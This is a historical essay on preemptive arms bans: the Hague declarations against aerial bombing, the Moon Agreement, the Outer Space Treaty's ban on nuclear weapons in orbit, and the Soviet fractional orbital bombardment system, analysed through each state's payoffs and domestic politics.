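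Royse suspects that Russia had a strategic motive. An aluminium airship built for it in St Petersburg had been wrecked while being filled with gas, and the designer then built another in Germany, which flew. Russia may have wanted to stop others from using a weapon it could not make. But the evidence is circumstantial, since no delegate mentioned any particular airship in the debates.

The declaration bound both sides in the Russo-Japanese War, and neither dropped bombs from the air. But both armies used balloons only for observation and kept them tethered, and the enemy would almost certainly have captured any balloon that drifted over its lines. The ban expired the day before Russia and Japan made peace. Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, an entry in the Dutch Treaty Database, gives the expiry date as 4 September 1905.

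By the time the second Hague conference met in June 1907, airships had become weapons. The French Lebaudy airship had made flights of about 60 miles in 1902 and 1903, at nearly 25 miles an hour. The army accepted its successor after tests, and French trials in 1905 showed that crews could drop bombs from an airship. France was planning a fleet to serve its eastern fortresses. Germany was building airships too and had reportedly held secret bombing trials near Metz. Italy had flown one in 1905, after a public appeal to which the king and his ministers gave money.

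When Belgium proposed renewing the ban, Germany said it would agree only if all the other great powers did. The condition was reasonable for a state that wanted to bind its rivals, but a German legal scholar whom Royse cites thought it was a polite refusal, since Germany could expect France to object.

Britain, which had not joined the ban in 1899, now led the campaign to renew it. Its delegate Lord Reay argued that land and sea were enough for military operations, according to a press cable printed as *Hague Peace Convention* in August 1907. Britain had spent only about £13,000 on military aeronautics in the previous financial year, and several writers of the time thought it feared a weapon that could fly over its navy. Smaller states also mostly supported the ban. Théodore Ruyssen, who led a French peace association, defended their position, arguing that aircraft would cost millions in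 equipment, arsenals and special schools, and that the larger powers would still have the advantage.

The conference adopted a declaration that would last until the end of a third peace conference. The U.S. State Department's *A Declaration Signed by the Delegates of the United States* (1907) dates it to 18 October. By Royse's count, Britain, Austria-Hungary and the United States were the only larger powers to support it. France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Japan and Spain did not sign. The third conference never met, so Watts describes the declaration as technically still in force. But it was irrelevant to a general European war because it ceased to apply as soon as a state that had not joined it entered the fighting. In 1911 an Italian airman carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane, against Ottoman forces in Libya.

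The conference did agree on a weaker rule. It extended an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to cover attacks "by whatever means", which included aircraft. France preferred this because it still allowed airships to attack defended places.

Most of this fits the inequality. As airships improved, the payoff came closer, and the states with the best airships refused to give it up. But air strength doesn't explain every government's choice. Japan had very little air power and still did not sign. The United States did sign, although the Wright brothers had flown 24 miles there in 1905. Royse attributes this to the American government's lack of interest. The army had no airship or aeroplane in 1907, and members of Congress had ridiculed the spending on Langley's machine, which one of them called a "mud duck". The government did not yet see a payoff for itself, even if American inventors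 might have expected one.

Public opinion had also changed by 1907. In 1899 newspapers had promised a disarmament conference, and delegates were under pressure to produce something. Before the 1907 conference, Russia announced that arms limits would not be on the agenda, so refusing a ban did less damage to a government's reputation. A Belgian delegate tried to revive the pressure by arguing that renewal would disprove the charge that states had accepted the first ban only because it had no military significance. This change may help explain why the ban failed, but not why France and Britain took opposite sides at the same conference.

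### The Moon Agreement, 1979

The Moon Agreement shows that a low payoff is not enough to secure a ban. In 1979 nobody could mine the Moon, and nobody knew whether it held anything worth bringing back. The UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote that December, after most of a decade of negotiation that included both superpowers. But the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed it, and France and India signed but did not ratify it.

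The agreement covers the Moon and all other bodies in the solar system other than Earth. It repeats some of the Outer Space Treaty's restrictions on weapons, but the dispute was about Article 11, which calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person may own resources while they are still in the ground. Parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. One of the regime's purposes is to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploration. Scientists may take samples, and missions may use local minerals to support themselves.

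The agreement was therefore a preemptive ban on owning resources in the ground and a promise to negotiate a regime for mining them. The US State Department argued that it imposed no moratorium on mining in the meantime, but this was disputed. Opponents replied that no company would invest in a mine if a later conference could rewrite the terms.

Poorer countries wanted rules that would stop the powers already in space from taking everything of value. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union refused to give up what they saw as traditional rights to exploit resources, and that the agreement failed because of this conflict.

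The possibility of valuable resources could make the forgone payoff large even if mining was unlikely. If the payoff in the first invented example were 5,000 instead of 50, a 10% chance of receiving it in 20 years would be worth about 188 today. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a party can leave the Moon Agreement with a year's notice. A government could have signed in 1979, waited to see whether mining became practical, and then withdrawn.

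The precedent probably mattered more. Governments were negotiating the law of the sea at the same time, and their draft treaty also applied the phrase "common heritage of mankind" to minerals on the deep ocean floor. Companies had already tested equipment for collecting those minerals, and many people expected mining to begin soon. A concession on the Moon would have weakened the American position on the seabed, where profits seemed likely to come much sooner. The United States refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules.

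The benefits were also small. The ban on dropping bombs from balloons at least protected each party from the others' bombs, but a lunar mine would not have threatened other states in the same way. The main beneficiaries would have been countries without space programmes, which had little to offer the space powers in exchange. Once the space powers stayed out, even those countries had little reason to join, because the agreement would bind hardly anyone able to mine the Moon.

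The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984, after only five ratifications. Some governments have since moved to allow commercial space mining instead. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2022 Saudi Arabia, one of the agreement's few parties, joined the American-led Artemis Accords, which state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim of national sovereignty. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, and its departure in 2024 left 17 parties.

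### Conviction and domestic politics

The inequality treats a state as a single person with settled interests. Much of the American opposition to the Moon Agreement came from the L5 Society, a small group that wanted people to live in space colonies. Its members lobbied senators against the agreement, and no president has submitted it to the Senate. They cared intensely about a future that most voters never thought about, while the benefits of ratifying would have gone mainly to foreigners. An estimate of what lunar minerals were worth to the United States would not have included this imbalance.

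The inequality also leaves out moral conviction. In 1899 the Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, compared bombing from the air to treachery because its victims could not guard against it, and he asked the conference to be chivalrous even in war. Royse concludes that humanitarian feeling played no part in the declaration, and claims that no power in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

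That is too confident, because the Netherlands had no prospect of leading in airships. Its interests and its scruples supported the same vote, so we can't tell from the result which of them moved the general. Royse's broader claim could also be circular if the only evidence that a weapon was ineffective is that states agreed to ban it. He avoids this for 1907 by documenting flights, spending and bombing trials separately from the votes.

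Adding a term for conscience would not solve the problem, because a large enough value for it could explain any decision after the fact. Better evidence would be a government that accepted a ban it judged to be against its interests, or that kept to one after the banned technology had become valuable. Such cases are hard to find among preemptive bans, because states tend to sign the ones that require them to give up little.

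## Why nuclear weapons in orbit were banned

The orbital ban tests whether limited usefulness can explain why states give up a weapon they know how to build. In September 1962 the US deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said there was no doubt that either superpower could put a thermonuclear weapon into orbit. Thirteen months later both governments supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 they signed a treaty banning them there. American engineers and officials had been assessing orbital bombs since 1946, long before anyone proposed a separate ban on them, so their early judgements are good evidence of how useful the weapon was.

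### How a bomb comes down from orbit

A satellite is always falling, but it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it at the same rate. At a height of 300 miles, it must travel at about 17,000 miles an hour to do this. A bomb released from the satellite already has that speed, so it stays in orbit alongside. *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), a pamphlet written for the public by President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, pointed out that a satellite therefore gains no special advantage from being directly over its target.

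Dropping the bomb straight down would require a rocket to cancel all of the bomb's forward speed. The advisers compared this to launching an intercontinental missile, except that the satellite would have to carry the rocket.

Slowing the bomb a little takes much less fuel. Controllers on the ground, or automatic equipment on board, first work out where the satellite is and which way it is pointing. While the satellite is still thousands of miles short of the target, a small rocket slows the warhead enough that it can't stay in orbit. The warhead then follows a long curve down into the atmosphere, where a heat shield has to protect it until it explodes.

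In the House Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration's *Space Handbook* (1959), engineers at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, calculated how much a rocket would need to slow a warhead to bring it down from orbit. For a warhead in a 300-mile orbit with 5,500 nautical miles in which to descend, the figure was less than 1,000 feet per second. That is about 4% of the warhead's speed, and roughly the speed of a shell from a light field gun. RAND considered this "an entirely reasonable" engineering problem.

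A target will rarely lie exactly under the satellite's path, so the warhead also needs a sideways push. Small corrections take little fuel, but by a rough calculation, hitting a city 1,000 nautical miles to one side would take a push of about 7,000 feet per second, seven times the braking push.

### Why other missiles did the job better

The need for that sideways push makes an orbital bomb slow to respond. A satellite 300 miles up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. The Earth turns beneath it, so at the equator each pass runs about 1,400 nautical miles west of the one before, and a given city comes within easy reach only a few times a day. If the order comes at the right moment, the bomb reaches its target in about 25 minutes, not much less than the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. Otherwise the attacker has to wait, whereas a missile in a silo or on a submarine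 within range can be fired at any time.

An attacker could shorten the wait by putting up many more bombs, but that would be expensive. The science advisers said that some early satellites had needed rockets weighing up to 1,000 times as much as the satellite, and they expected the ratio to fall only to between 50 and 100. Each orbital bomb would also need its own braking rocket, guidance system and power supply. Technicians can repair a missile in its silo, but RAND warned that the equipment in orbit would have to work for a long time without attention, or the cost of replacing failed satellites would become unbearable.

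Accuracy was a further problem. RAND calculated that an error of one hundredth of a degree in measuring the satellite's orientation would make the warhead miss by a nautical mile after a 5,500-mile descent. That would hardly matter for a bomb of several megatons aimed at a city, but it could leave a missile silo intact. Land-based missiles had the advantage of starting from a fixed, surveyed point.

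A satellite is also easier to find than a submarine, because it follows a predictable path in full view of enemy radar. An enemy could track it for months before a war and attack it without striking anyone's territory.

Orbital bombs did have some advantages. RAND noted that crews could launch them at leisure in peacetime, from a few convenient sites, using whichever fuel carried the heaviest load. The bombs could approach from unexpected directions, and an enemy could not destroy them by bombing the country that owned them. But the most important benefit was the ability to survive a surprise attack, and by the early 1960s American submarines carrying Polaris missiles gave the United States a force that could do this.

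### What American advisers concluded

In 1946 the Douglas Aircraft Company produced the first serious American study of satellites, which covered their use as weapons. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Douglas concluded that operators could bring a satellite down on a chosen target like a missile, but that satellites would be more useful for reconnaissance, weather forecasting, navigation and communications. *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, a documentary history, records that engineers at Project RAND, then part of Douglas, ruled out using satellites to carry weapons.

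At a RAND conference in 1949, the objection to orbital weapons was that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the time to put into orbit. That stopped being true within about a decade, but official opinion of the idea hardly changed. In 1955 the National Security Council, which advises the president, held that large satellites could conceivably attack targets on Earth but would "always be a poor choice for the purpose". In 1958 the president's science advisers accepted that orbital bombing would become possible, but they called most such schemes clumsy and ineffective and concluded that the earth was "after all, the best weapons carrier".

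RAND's calculations that year do not contradict this. RAND was examining whether a bomb could come down from orbit, while the science advisers were asking why anyone would want to put one there, and both described the same long, shallow descent.

In a 1962 intelligence estimate on the Soviet space programme, summarised in *The Province of All Mankind*, the CIA thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to deploy orbital weapons soon. It expected such weapons to compare badly with intercontinental missiles in accuracy, reaction time, flexibility and vulnerability until the end of the decade. But it warned that Moscow might launch one as propaganda, perhaps by 1965, and admitted that it was poor at identifying Soviet military space projects.

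The American assessments were partly self-interested. In 1958, two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, called for research on orbital bombing, but Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles forbade the Air Force even to consider it in its plans. The Eisenhower administration was developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union and wanted other countries to accept them as harmless. American bombs in orbit would have given Moscow an excuse to treat every American satellite as a possible attack. That year officials also stopped calling the military satellite programme a "weapons system", to reduce the risk of diplomatic protests.

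Nuclear weapons in orbit were less useful to the United States than missiles, and deploying them would also have endangered satellites that the government valued far more.

### The case for bombs in orbit

Air Force planners continued to argue for orbital weapons despite Quarles's order. The government allowed some preliminary research, and the planners commissioned studies such as *Strategic Orbital System* and *Earth Satellite Weapon System*. Their main argument was that the Soviet Union was probably already working on the weapon. In August 1960 Soviet engineers recovered a 10,000-pound satellite full of animals within seven miles of the intended landing point, and Putt reasoned that they could land a bomb in the same way. After two cosmonauts had flown in 1961, Khrushchev said that his country could replace them with other loads and send these anywhere on Earth.

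Some advocates argued that the critics were judging a new technology by old weapons. Roy Johnson, the first director of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, told Congress in 1958 that 20 years of work might produce a death ray, and that a man in a satellite would be well placed to aim it. He conceded that the sceptics were probably right if one thought only of existing weapons. Two Air Force engineers, Majors Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, dismissed the problem of cost. They wrote that the ancient Egyptians had spent a large share of their income on pyramids, and that Americans could put the pyramids into orbit with a similar effort.

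The journalist Frank Bristow argued more carefully that orbital weapons could make accidental war less likely. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may fire them on a false alarm. If some of its weapons were safe in orbit, Bristow thought, the government could check the warning before firing.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the leading theorists of nuclear deterrence, was the best-known defender of this kind of argument. He thought that orbital bombs would supplement missiles, submarines and bombers rather than replace them, and that adding them might make Khrushchev less confident of getting away with a surprise attack. If so, a ban would make war slightly more likely. Schelling attributed the public outcry to "intellectual laziness" because, in his view, people objected to the idea of weapons in space without asking what these particular weapons would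 do.

Schelling also criticised treating the ban as a test of good faith. Many people argued that if the superpowers could not agree to give up a weapon that was difficult and expensive to deploy, they would never give up anything else. He compared this to a man who gives up smoking for his health, comes to treat it as a test of willpower, and then ignores evidence that smoking is good for him.

Bristow's point about deterrence is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how much an orbital bomb would add to existing deterrents. An attacker in the early 1960s already had to worry about submarines it could not find. A few bombs on predictable paths, each able to reach a given city only at certain times, would have complicated its plans only slightly. If both sides had put up bombs, enemy warheads would have passed over each of them every day. Some could have approached from directions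 that radars did not cover, which might have made governments more nervous about false alarms, the opposite of what Bristow hoped.

### Starfish Prime

While officials argued about bombs in orbit, the United States was testing nuclear explosions in space. Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaii time, a Thor rocket carried a 1.4-megaton warhead 248 miles above the Pacific, where it exploded. The test, called Starfish Prime, was meant to show whether nuclear explosions in space could disable missiles, satellites and communications. The sky over Hawaii turned green, then pink, then deep red. On Oahu, some 900 miles away, streetlights failed and burglar alarms went off. Radio links across the Pacific broke down.

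The explosion did its lasting damage in orbit. It released electrons that the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt of intense radiation. These electrons ruined the solar cells of at least six satellites, including American ones for weather, navigation and communications, a Soviet one, and Ariel 1, Britain's first. Scientists at a meeting NASA helped organise estimated that in the worst part of the belt, a billion electrons a second would hit each square centimetre of a satellite.

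President Kennedy was committed to landing people on the Moon, and less than a month after Starfish Prime he asked his advisers whether more explosions would make the trip impossible. He wanted to postpone any test that might endanger the next astronaut and to drop some of the others. He also said there was little use in telling the Russians about the problem of electrons in space and then adding more electrons. Protests had begun before Starfish Prime and grew after it. The Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov called the resumption of American tests sabotage, although the Soviet Union had exploded two small weapons in space in 1961 and would explode two much larger ones that October.

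In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended nuclear explosions in space by forbidding tests there, in the atmosphere and under water. Starfish Prime was one reason Kennedy wanted the treaty, though the public worried more about radioactive fallout from tests in the atmosphere.

Starfish Prime affected the value of orbital weapons in one way, by showing that a nuclear explosion could cripple satellites over a huge area. The Air Force used the results to develop Program 437, a nuclear-armed missile for destroying satellites, and orbiting bombs would have been among its targets. The test's connection with orbital bombing was otherwise indirect, because a bomb dropped from orbit on a city would explode near the ground and would not fill space with electrons. The test ban also left states free to put bombs into orbit, whether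 or not they had been tested.

### Kennedy considers a ban without inspectors

For years, both superpowers had supported keeping nuclear weapons out of space, but usually as part of a plan for general and complete disarmament that nobody expected to succeed. American officials had considered a narrower agreement. An Eisenhower-era study published with Defense Secretary Thomas Gates's *Letter From Gates to Herter* listed a ban on weapons in orbit among the measures suitable for immediate negotiation. In the spring of 1962, Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, surprised the Americans by proposing a separate ban at the disarmament talks in Geneva without consulting them.

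Kennedy had an interagency committee study the question that May. It first recommended firm opposition because Green's proposal included no inspections. Kennedy was willing to accept this advice but asked whether the committee had considered a declaration that each side would check by its own means. It had not fully done so, and he ordered more work. He wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a declaration might be in the American interest if nothing better was available, and he questioned whether the government had to demand inspectors for every kind of disarmament.

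According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had three objections:

- A ban would hamper other American military programmes in space.
- It would set an unwelcome precedent for arms control without inspection.
- It would give the Soviet Union a "free period" to develop an orbital weapon in secret, with no fear that the United States would overtake it.

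The Chiefs also thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, so they expected the benefits given up under a ban to grow.

The objection about precedent was serious in 1962. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests had stalled because the United States demanded inspections on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union refused them. If the United States accepted an orbital ban without inspectors, the Soviet Union could ask why the United States needed them for anything else. The first objection was easier to meet, because the ban could cover only bombs. The third concerned risk, and the government responded by preparing for the possibility that the Soviet Union would put up bombs. In August 1963, two months before the United States endorsed the UN resolution, Kennedy gave Program 437 top priority, so the ban did not save all the money the country was spending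 on such preparations.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had set up in 1961, supported a declaration and described a "multiplier effect" in which one side builds a weapon, the other builds a defence, the first modifies the weapon to get past it, and so on. Bombs in orbit would have led to weapons for destroying them, and then to measures to protect them. A ban would let both sides avoid an expensive and dangerous competition that neither had much reason to want.

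### Gilpatric's speech and the Soviet refusal

Gilpatric announced the American position in South Bend, Indiana, on 5 September 1962. "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit," he said (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons*). He called orbital bombing "not rational military strategy for either side in the foreseeable future" and argued that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. He also warned that the United States would respond if the Soviet Union put such weapons into space.

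The government gave up little by making this unilateral promise, since it had no programme to cancel. The speech still drew criticism. Air Force Magazine (1962) reported a growing controversy in Congress over whether the military was doing enough in space, and the same issue discussed a proposal to deny the Soviet Union access to space until it proved its peaceful intent.

On 2 October Kennedy overruled the Chiefs and approved an approach to Moscow. In reply, on 17 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told the Americans that a ban would have to come with the removal of US military bases from Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union was demanding a large concession for giving up a weapon of doubtful value, perhaps because it thought the United States wanted the ban more.

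Eleven months later Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree, and it had dropped the demand about bases. The missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more interested in arms control. Mexico had proposed a draft treaty in June 1963. In July, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to ask about an orbital ban while negotiating the test ban in Moscow. The success of those talks removed another obstacle.

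There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than American thinking because most of the available records are American. According to a report released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, a Soviet contact named Stashevski told an American official that their informal conversation had made senior people in Moscow more aware of the problem. Stashevski had an obvious reason to flatter the official. The Soviet Union had also been developing fractional orbital missiles since 1961, so it saw value in at least some military uses of orbit.

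### Resolution 1884

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records senior American officials choosing the weakest form of agreement available at a meeting on 8 October 1963. Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement, but Kennedy preferred a non-binding General Assembly resolution, which would not need the approval of Congress. Rusk described a resolution as the bottom of a ladder of obligations that the two countries might climb later.

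The Joint Chiefs had earlier complained that a ban without inspectors would set a bad precedent, but they now opposed inspection in this case. The minutes do not give their reason, but presumably they did not want Soviet officials to examine American satellites before launch, because many carried secret cameras.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that the United States could manage without inspectors because there were still few objects in orbit. A large force of bombs would be conspicuous even if nobody could see inside the satellites, and he thought the appearance of 100 to 500 new objects would be reason to worry. His argument relied on the fact that an orbital force needed many satellites to threaten a given city at all times, which made it easier to notice. A weapon that was dangerous in small numbers would have been much harder to ban without inspectors.

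Wiesner's check would fail if states could lawfully orbit large numbers of other nuclear-armed satellites, and for a time the Pentagon wanted to leave that option open. Its officials preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons", partly in case they ever wanted to orbit small nuclear weapons to shoot down missiles. Rusk replied that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that the United States should not make the agreement if it could not say so plainly. The Chiefs' representative accepted this.

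The officials also checked whether a ban would affect nuclear-powered rockets. It would not affect Rover, a project to heat a rocket's fuel with a reactor. The effect on Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, was less clear, but the test ban already ruled that project out. The orbital ban would leave almost all of the government's other space work unaffected.

The final conclusions in the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* include a public statement that would let the United States raise inspection again or withdraw. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

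The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomes the two superpowers' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. It calls on all states not to place such weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space "in any other manner", and not to encourage or take part in others' attempts to do so.

Both superpowers treated the resolution as conditional. In another American record released by the NRO, a Soviet ambassador says his government strictly observes it, on the understanding that other states will do the same.

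### What each side obtained

Each government obtained the other's promise not to start an expensive competition. The United States also strengthened the distinction it had been trying to draw since the 1950s between military satellites and aggressive ones. In August 1962 Kennedy had ordered officials to defend the American space programme on this basis. Cameras in orbit served the armed forces, but the administration argued that they kept the peace by showing each side what the other was doing, whereas a bomb in orbit threatened everyone beneath it.

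The Soviet Union had long held that photographing its territory from above violated its sovereignty, whether the camera was on a balloon, an aircraft or a satellite. In May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The CIA's main worry about a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites, which would have deprived the United States of its best source of information about Soviet missiles.

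*The Province of All Mankind* calls tacit Soviet acceptance of spy satellites the biggest prize of all, but the ban may not have caused it. Soviet attitudes had changed by the summer of 1963, which the book attributes to the growing usefulness of the Soviet Union's own spy satellites and to a realisation that secrecy led Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. At the October meeting, Rusk likewise said that the Soviets seemed to be accepting reconnaissance because they were doing it themselves. The CIA's representative answered that reconnaissance had been his agency's only problem with the ban.

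Soviet acceptance of spy satellites looks more like a condition that made the ban possible than a concession made in exchange for it. If Moscow had still been trying to outlaw them in 1963, the United States would have been much less willing to let the UN debate weapons in orbit. By agreeing to forbid only bombs, the two governments also made it harder for either to argue later that all military satellites were illegitimate.

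### From resolution to treaty

The race to the Moon, more than any new fear of orbital bombs, turned the resolution into a treaty. In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American one followed within months. American officials worried that whichever country sent people first might claim territory. In May President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty to rule out such claims and keep weapons off the Moon, and the American and Soviet governments both submitted drafts on 16 June.

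The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, later said that the two sides agreed on about 80% of the text when talks opened in Geneva in July. Much of the wording came from earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the United States quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any American plans. The clause on orbiting bombs had the most obvious military importance of any part of the treaty, but it was among the easiest to agree on.

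The negotiators argued much more about inspection on the Moon. The United States wanted access to other countries' stations at all times. The Soviet Union wanted visits to be reciprocal, which the Americans feared would let it refuse inspectors by not sending any of its own. The other dispute was about satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The Soviet Union insisted that a country allowing one party to build a station must offer the same right to all. Countries that already had American stations, including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, objected.

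The deadlock ended when the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations and the United States, in return, accepted that visits on the Moon would be reciprocal and require advance notice. Neither side tried to extend inspection to satellites in orbit.

States without space programmes wanted a broader ban. India called it disastrous that the American proposals did not cover conventional weapons in space, and Mongolia warned that allowing military equipment would make it easier to add more weapons later. The treaty did not include the broader ban they wanted, but the General Assembly approved it unanimously on 19 December 1966.

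### What Article IV forbids and allows

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs applies everywhere in space, but it only forbids states to orbit, install or station weapons of mass destruction. Its wording closely follows Resolution 1884, though it leaves out the resolution's clause against helping others do these things.

The second paragraph is much stricter, but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Parties must use them only for peaceful purposes and may not set up military bases, test any kind of weapon or hold military manoeuvres there. They may send soldiers to do scientific research and use any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

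| Activity | In orbit or elsewhere in open space | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Stationing conventional weapons | Allowed | Not named, but hard to reconcile with "peaceful purposes" |
| Testing weapons | Allowed if no weapon of mass destruction is stationed there; the 1963 treaty bans nuclear test explosions | Forbidden for every type of weapon |
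| Military bases and manoeuvres | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Soldiers doing peaceful research | Allowed | Allowed |

The first paragraph bans almost nothing that armed forces wanted from space. Reconnaissance, navigation and communications satellites are legal, even when they help to aim nuclear missiles. Ground-based anti-satellite missiles are also legal, and states may even build orbital bombs if they keep them on Earth. A nuclear weapon intended to destroy satellites is illegal if a state stations it in orbit, which would apply to the one Russia is reportedly developing.

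Su (2015), in *Space Arms Control*, considers the omission of conventional weapons the article's largest loophole. Some scholars think the negotiators did not foresee such weapons, others that the United States left them out deliberately. Su finds the first explanation unconvincing, because in 1960 the Pentagon had approved a programme to send an interceptor into orbit to destroy Soviet satellites. Later attempts to extend the 1967 limits have made no meaningful progress in 45 years, according to Tepper and Romano (2026) in *A Farewell to Space Arms Control*.

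The treaty does not define "place" or "station", so lawyers disagree about when a weapon counts as having been put in orbit. They also disagree about whether a nuclear device for deflecting an asteroid would be a weapon.

### The Senate accepts a ban it cannot inspect

When the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the Outer Space Treaty in March 1967, senators asked whether the United States could inspect Soviet satellites for nuclear weapons, and officials said it could not. Senator Strom Thurmond said the treaty would be a mere scrap of paper to the Soviet Union.

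Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance admitted that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons into orbit without the United States knowing. He argued that so few would not be a significant threat, since missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more effective. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the treaty would require more military work in space, including better reconnaissance and further research on anti-satellite weapons.

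Vance answered that the United States did not need to detect the first few bombs, because cheating on that scale would gain the Soviet Union almost nothing, and that it expected to notice a force large enough to matter. This reasoning would fail if even one hidden weapon in orbit became valuable. Few senators expected that in 1967, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April.

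## The orbital ban under pressure, from Soviet missiles to Russia's reported nuclear satellite

A ban comes under pressure when obeying it costs a party more, or protects it less, than when it signed. Pressure can take four forms:

- The banned activity acquires a payoff that it lacked when states agreed to forbid it.
- A party finds a loophole, a lawful activity that brings much of the forbidden benefit.
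- Governments suspect a party of breaking the ban or preparing to break it.
- A party withdraws or threatens to.

No state has given notice of withdrawal from the Outer Space Treaty. But when it opened for signature, the Soviet Union was already testing a missile that a loophole in the treaty allowed. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a weapon that would breach Article IV, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and would serve a purpose that hardly existed in 1967.

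### A missile that stops short of a full orbit

An ordinary intercontinental missile sends its warhead on an arc that peaks more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, and the warhead lands about half an hour after launch. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) instead puts the warhead into a low orbit, about 160 kilometres up. A small rocket then slows the warhead so that it comes down before completing an orbit.

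The low path hides the warhead from radar for longer. Most radars cannot detect objects below the horizon, so they first detect an object at height h from a distance of about √(2Rh + h²), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. A warhead 1,200 kilometres up becomes detectable about 4,100 kilometres away. One at 160 kilometres becomes detectable only about 1,440 kilometres away, a distance it covers in three minutes.

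In the 1960s the main American warning radars, in Greenland, Alaska and England, covered the northern approaches, the shortest route from the Soviet Union. A FOBS could avoid them by flying south from Kazakhstan, crossing the Antarctic and reaching the United States from the south. By a rough calculation, this route to Washington is 30,000 kilometres long and takes a little over an hour, twice as long as an ordinary missile's flight. The attacker would accept the longer flight in exchange for surprise, which mattered most against bombers that needed several minutes' warning to take off.

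A FOBS therefore offered one of the main advantages of a bomb stationed in orbit without most of the drawbacks, because it stayed in a silo until it was fired. But putting a warhead into orbit took more energy than throwing it in an arc, so the warhead had to be much smaller. The ordinary version of the Soviet R-36 missile could carry a bomb of around 20 megatons, while most estimates for the orbital version are between two and five megatons. The orbital version was also less accurate.

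The Soviet leadership approved the missile's development in April 1962, a month after Khrushchev boasted of a global rocket that would make American warning radars useless. Engineers attempted the first orbital tests in late 1966. They launched another, Cosmos 139, on 25 January 1967, two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. Nine such flights took place that year, including one on 18 October, eight days after the treaty came into force.

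### McNamara's defence of the Soviet tests

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, disclosed the Soviet programme at a press conference on 3 November 1967. He thought the weapon could be ready in 1968 but denied that it would violate the treaty, because in his view a warhead that came down before completing one revolution had not been placed in orbit. He said the United States had considered a similar weapon years earlier and rejected it. He also said that new over-the-horizon radars would restore most of the lost warning time.

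McNamara's distinction between partial and full orbits is weaker than it sounds, because whether an object is in orbit depends on its speed and direction, not on how many times it has circled the Earth. If the braking rocket failed, a FOBS warhead would keep circling. The Soviet Union itself announced the 1967 tests under the name Cosmos, which it used for satellites.

Moscow had a better defence, because Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing rockets that could put them there. Nobody has shown that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and the finished missiles would be kept in silos on Soviet soil. A FOBS could break the treaty only during a nuclear attack, when the treaty would hardly matter.

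McNamara also had political reasons to be lenient. The Johnson administration had won the Senate's unanimous consent to the treaty only six months earlier, and it wanted to open talks with Moscow on limiting missiles and missile defences. Accusing Moscow of cheating would have damaged both the treaty and the prospect of talks.

### The end of the Soviet system

The Soviet Union considered FOBS a lawful form of orbital bombing and was free to build a large force. It built only eighteen FOBS launchers, all at the Baikonur test range, when it had roughly 1,500 intercontinental missile launchers in total. This limited use supports the American view that orbital bombing had little to offer.

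Accounts differ on when the system entered and left service. According to Russian histories, the armed forces accepted the missile in November 1968 and put the first regiment on alert in August 1969, while some Western accounts give 1968 as the start of service. Most sources date the missile's retirement to 1982 or early 1983, though dismantling of the silos may have continued after that.

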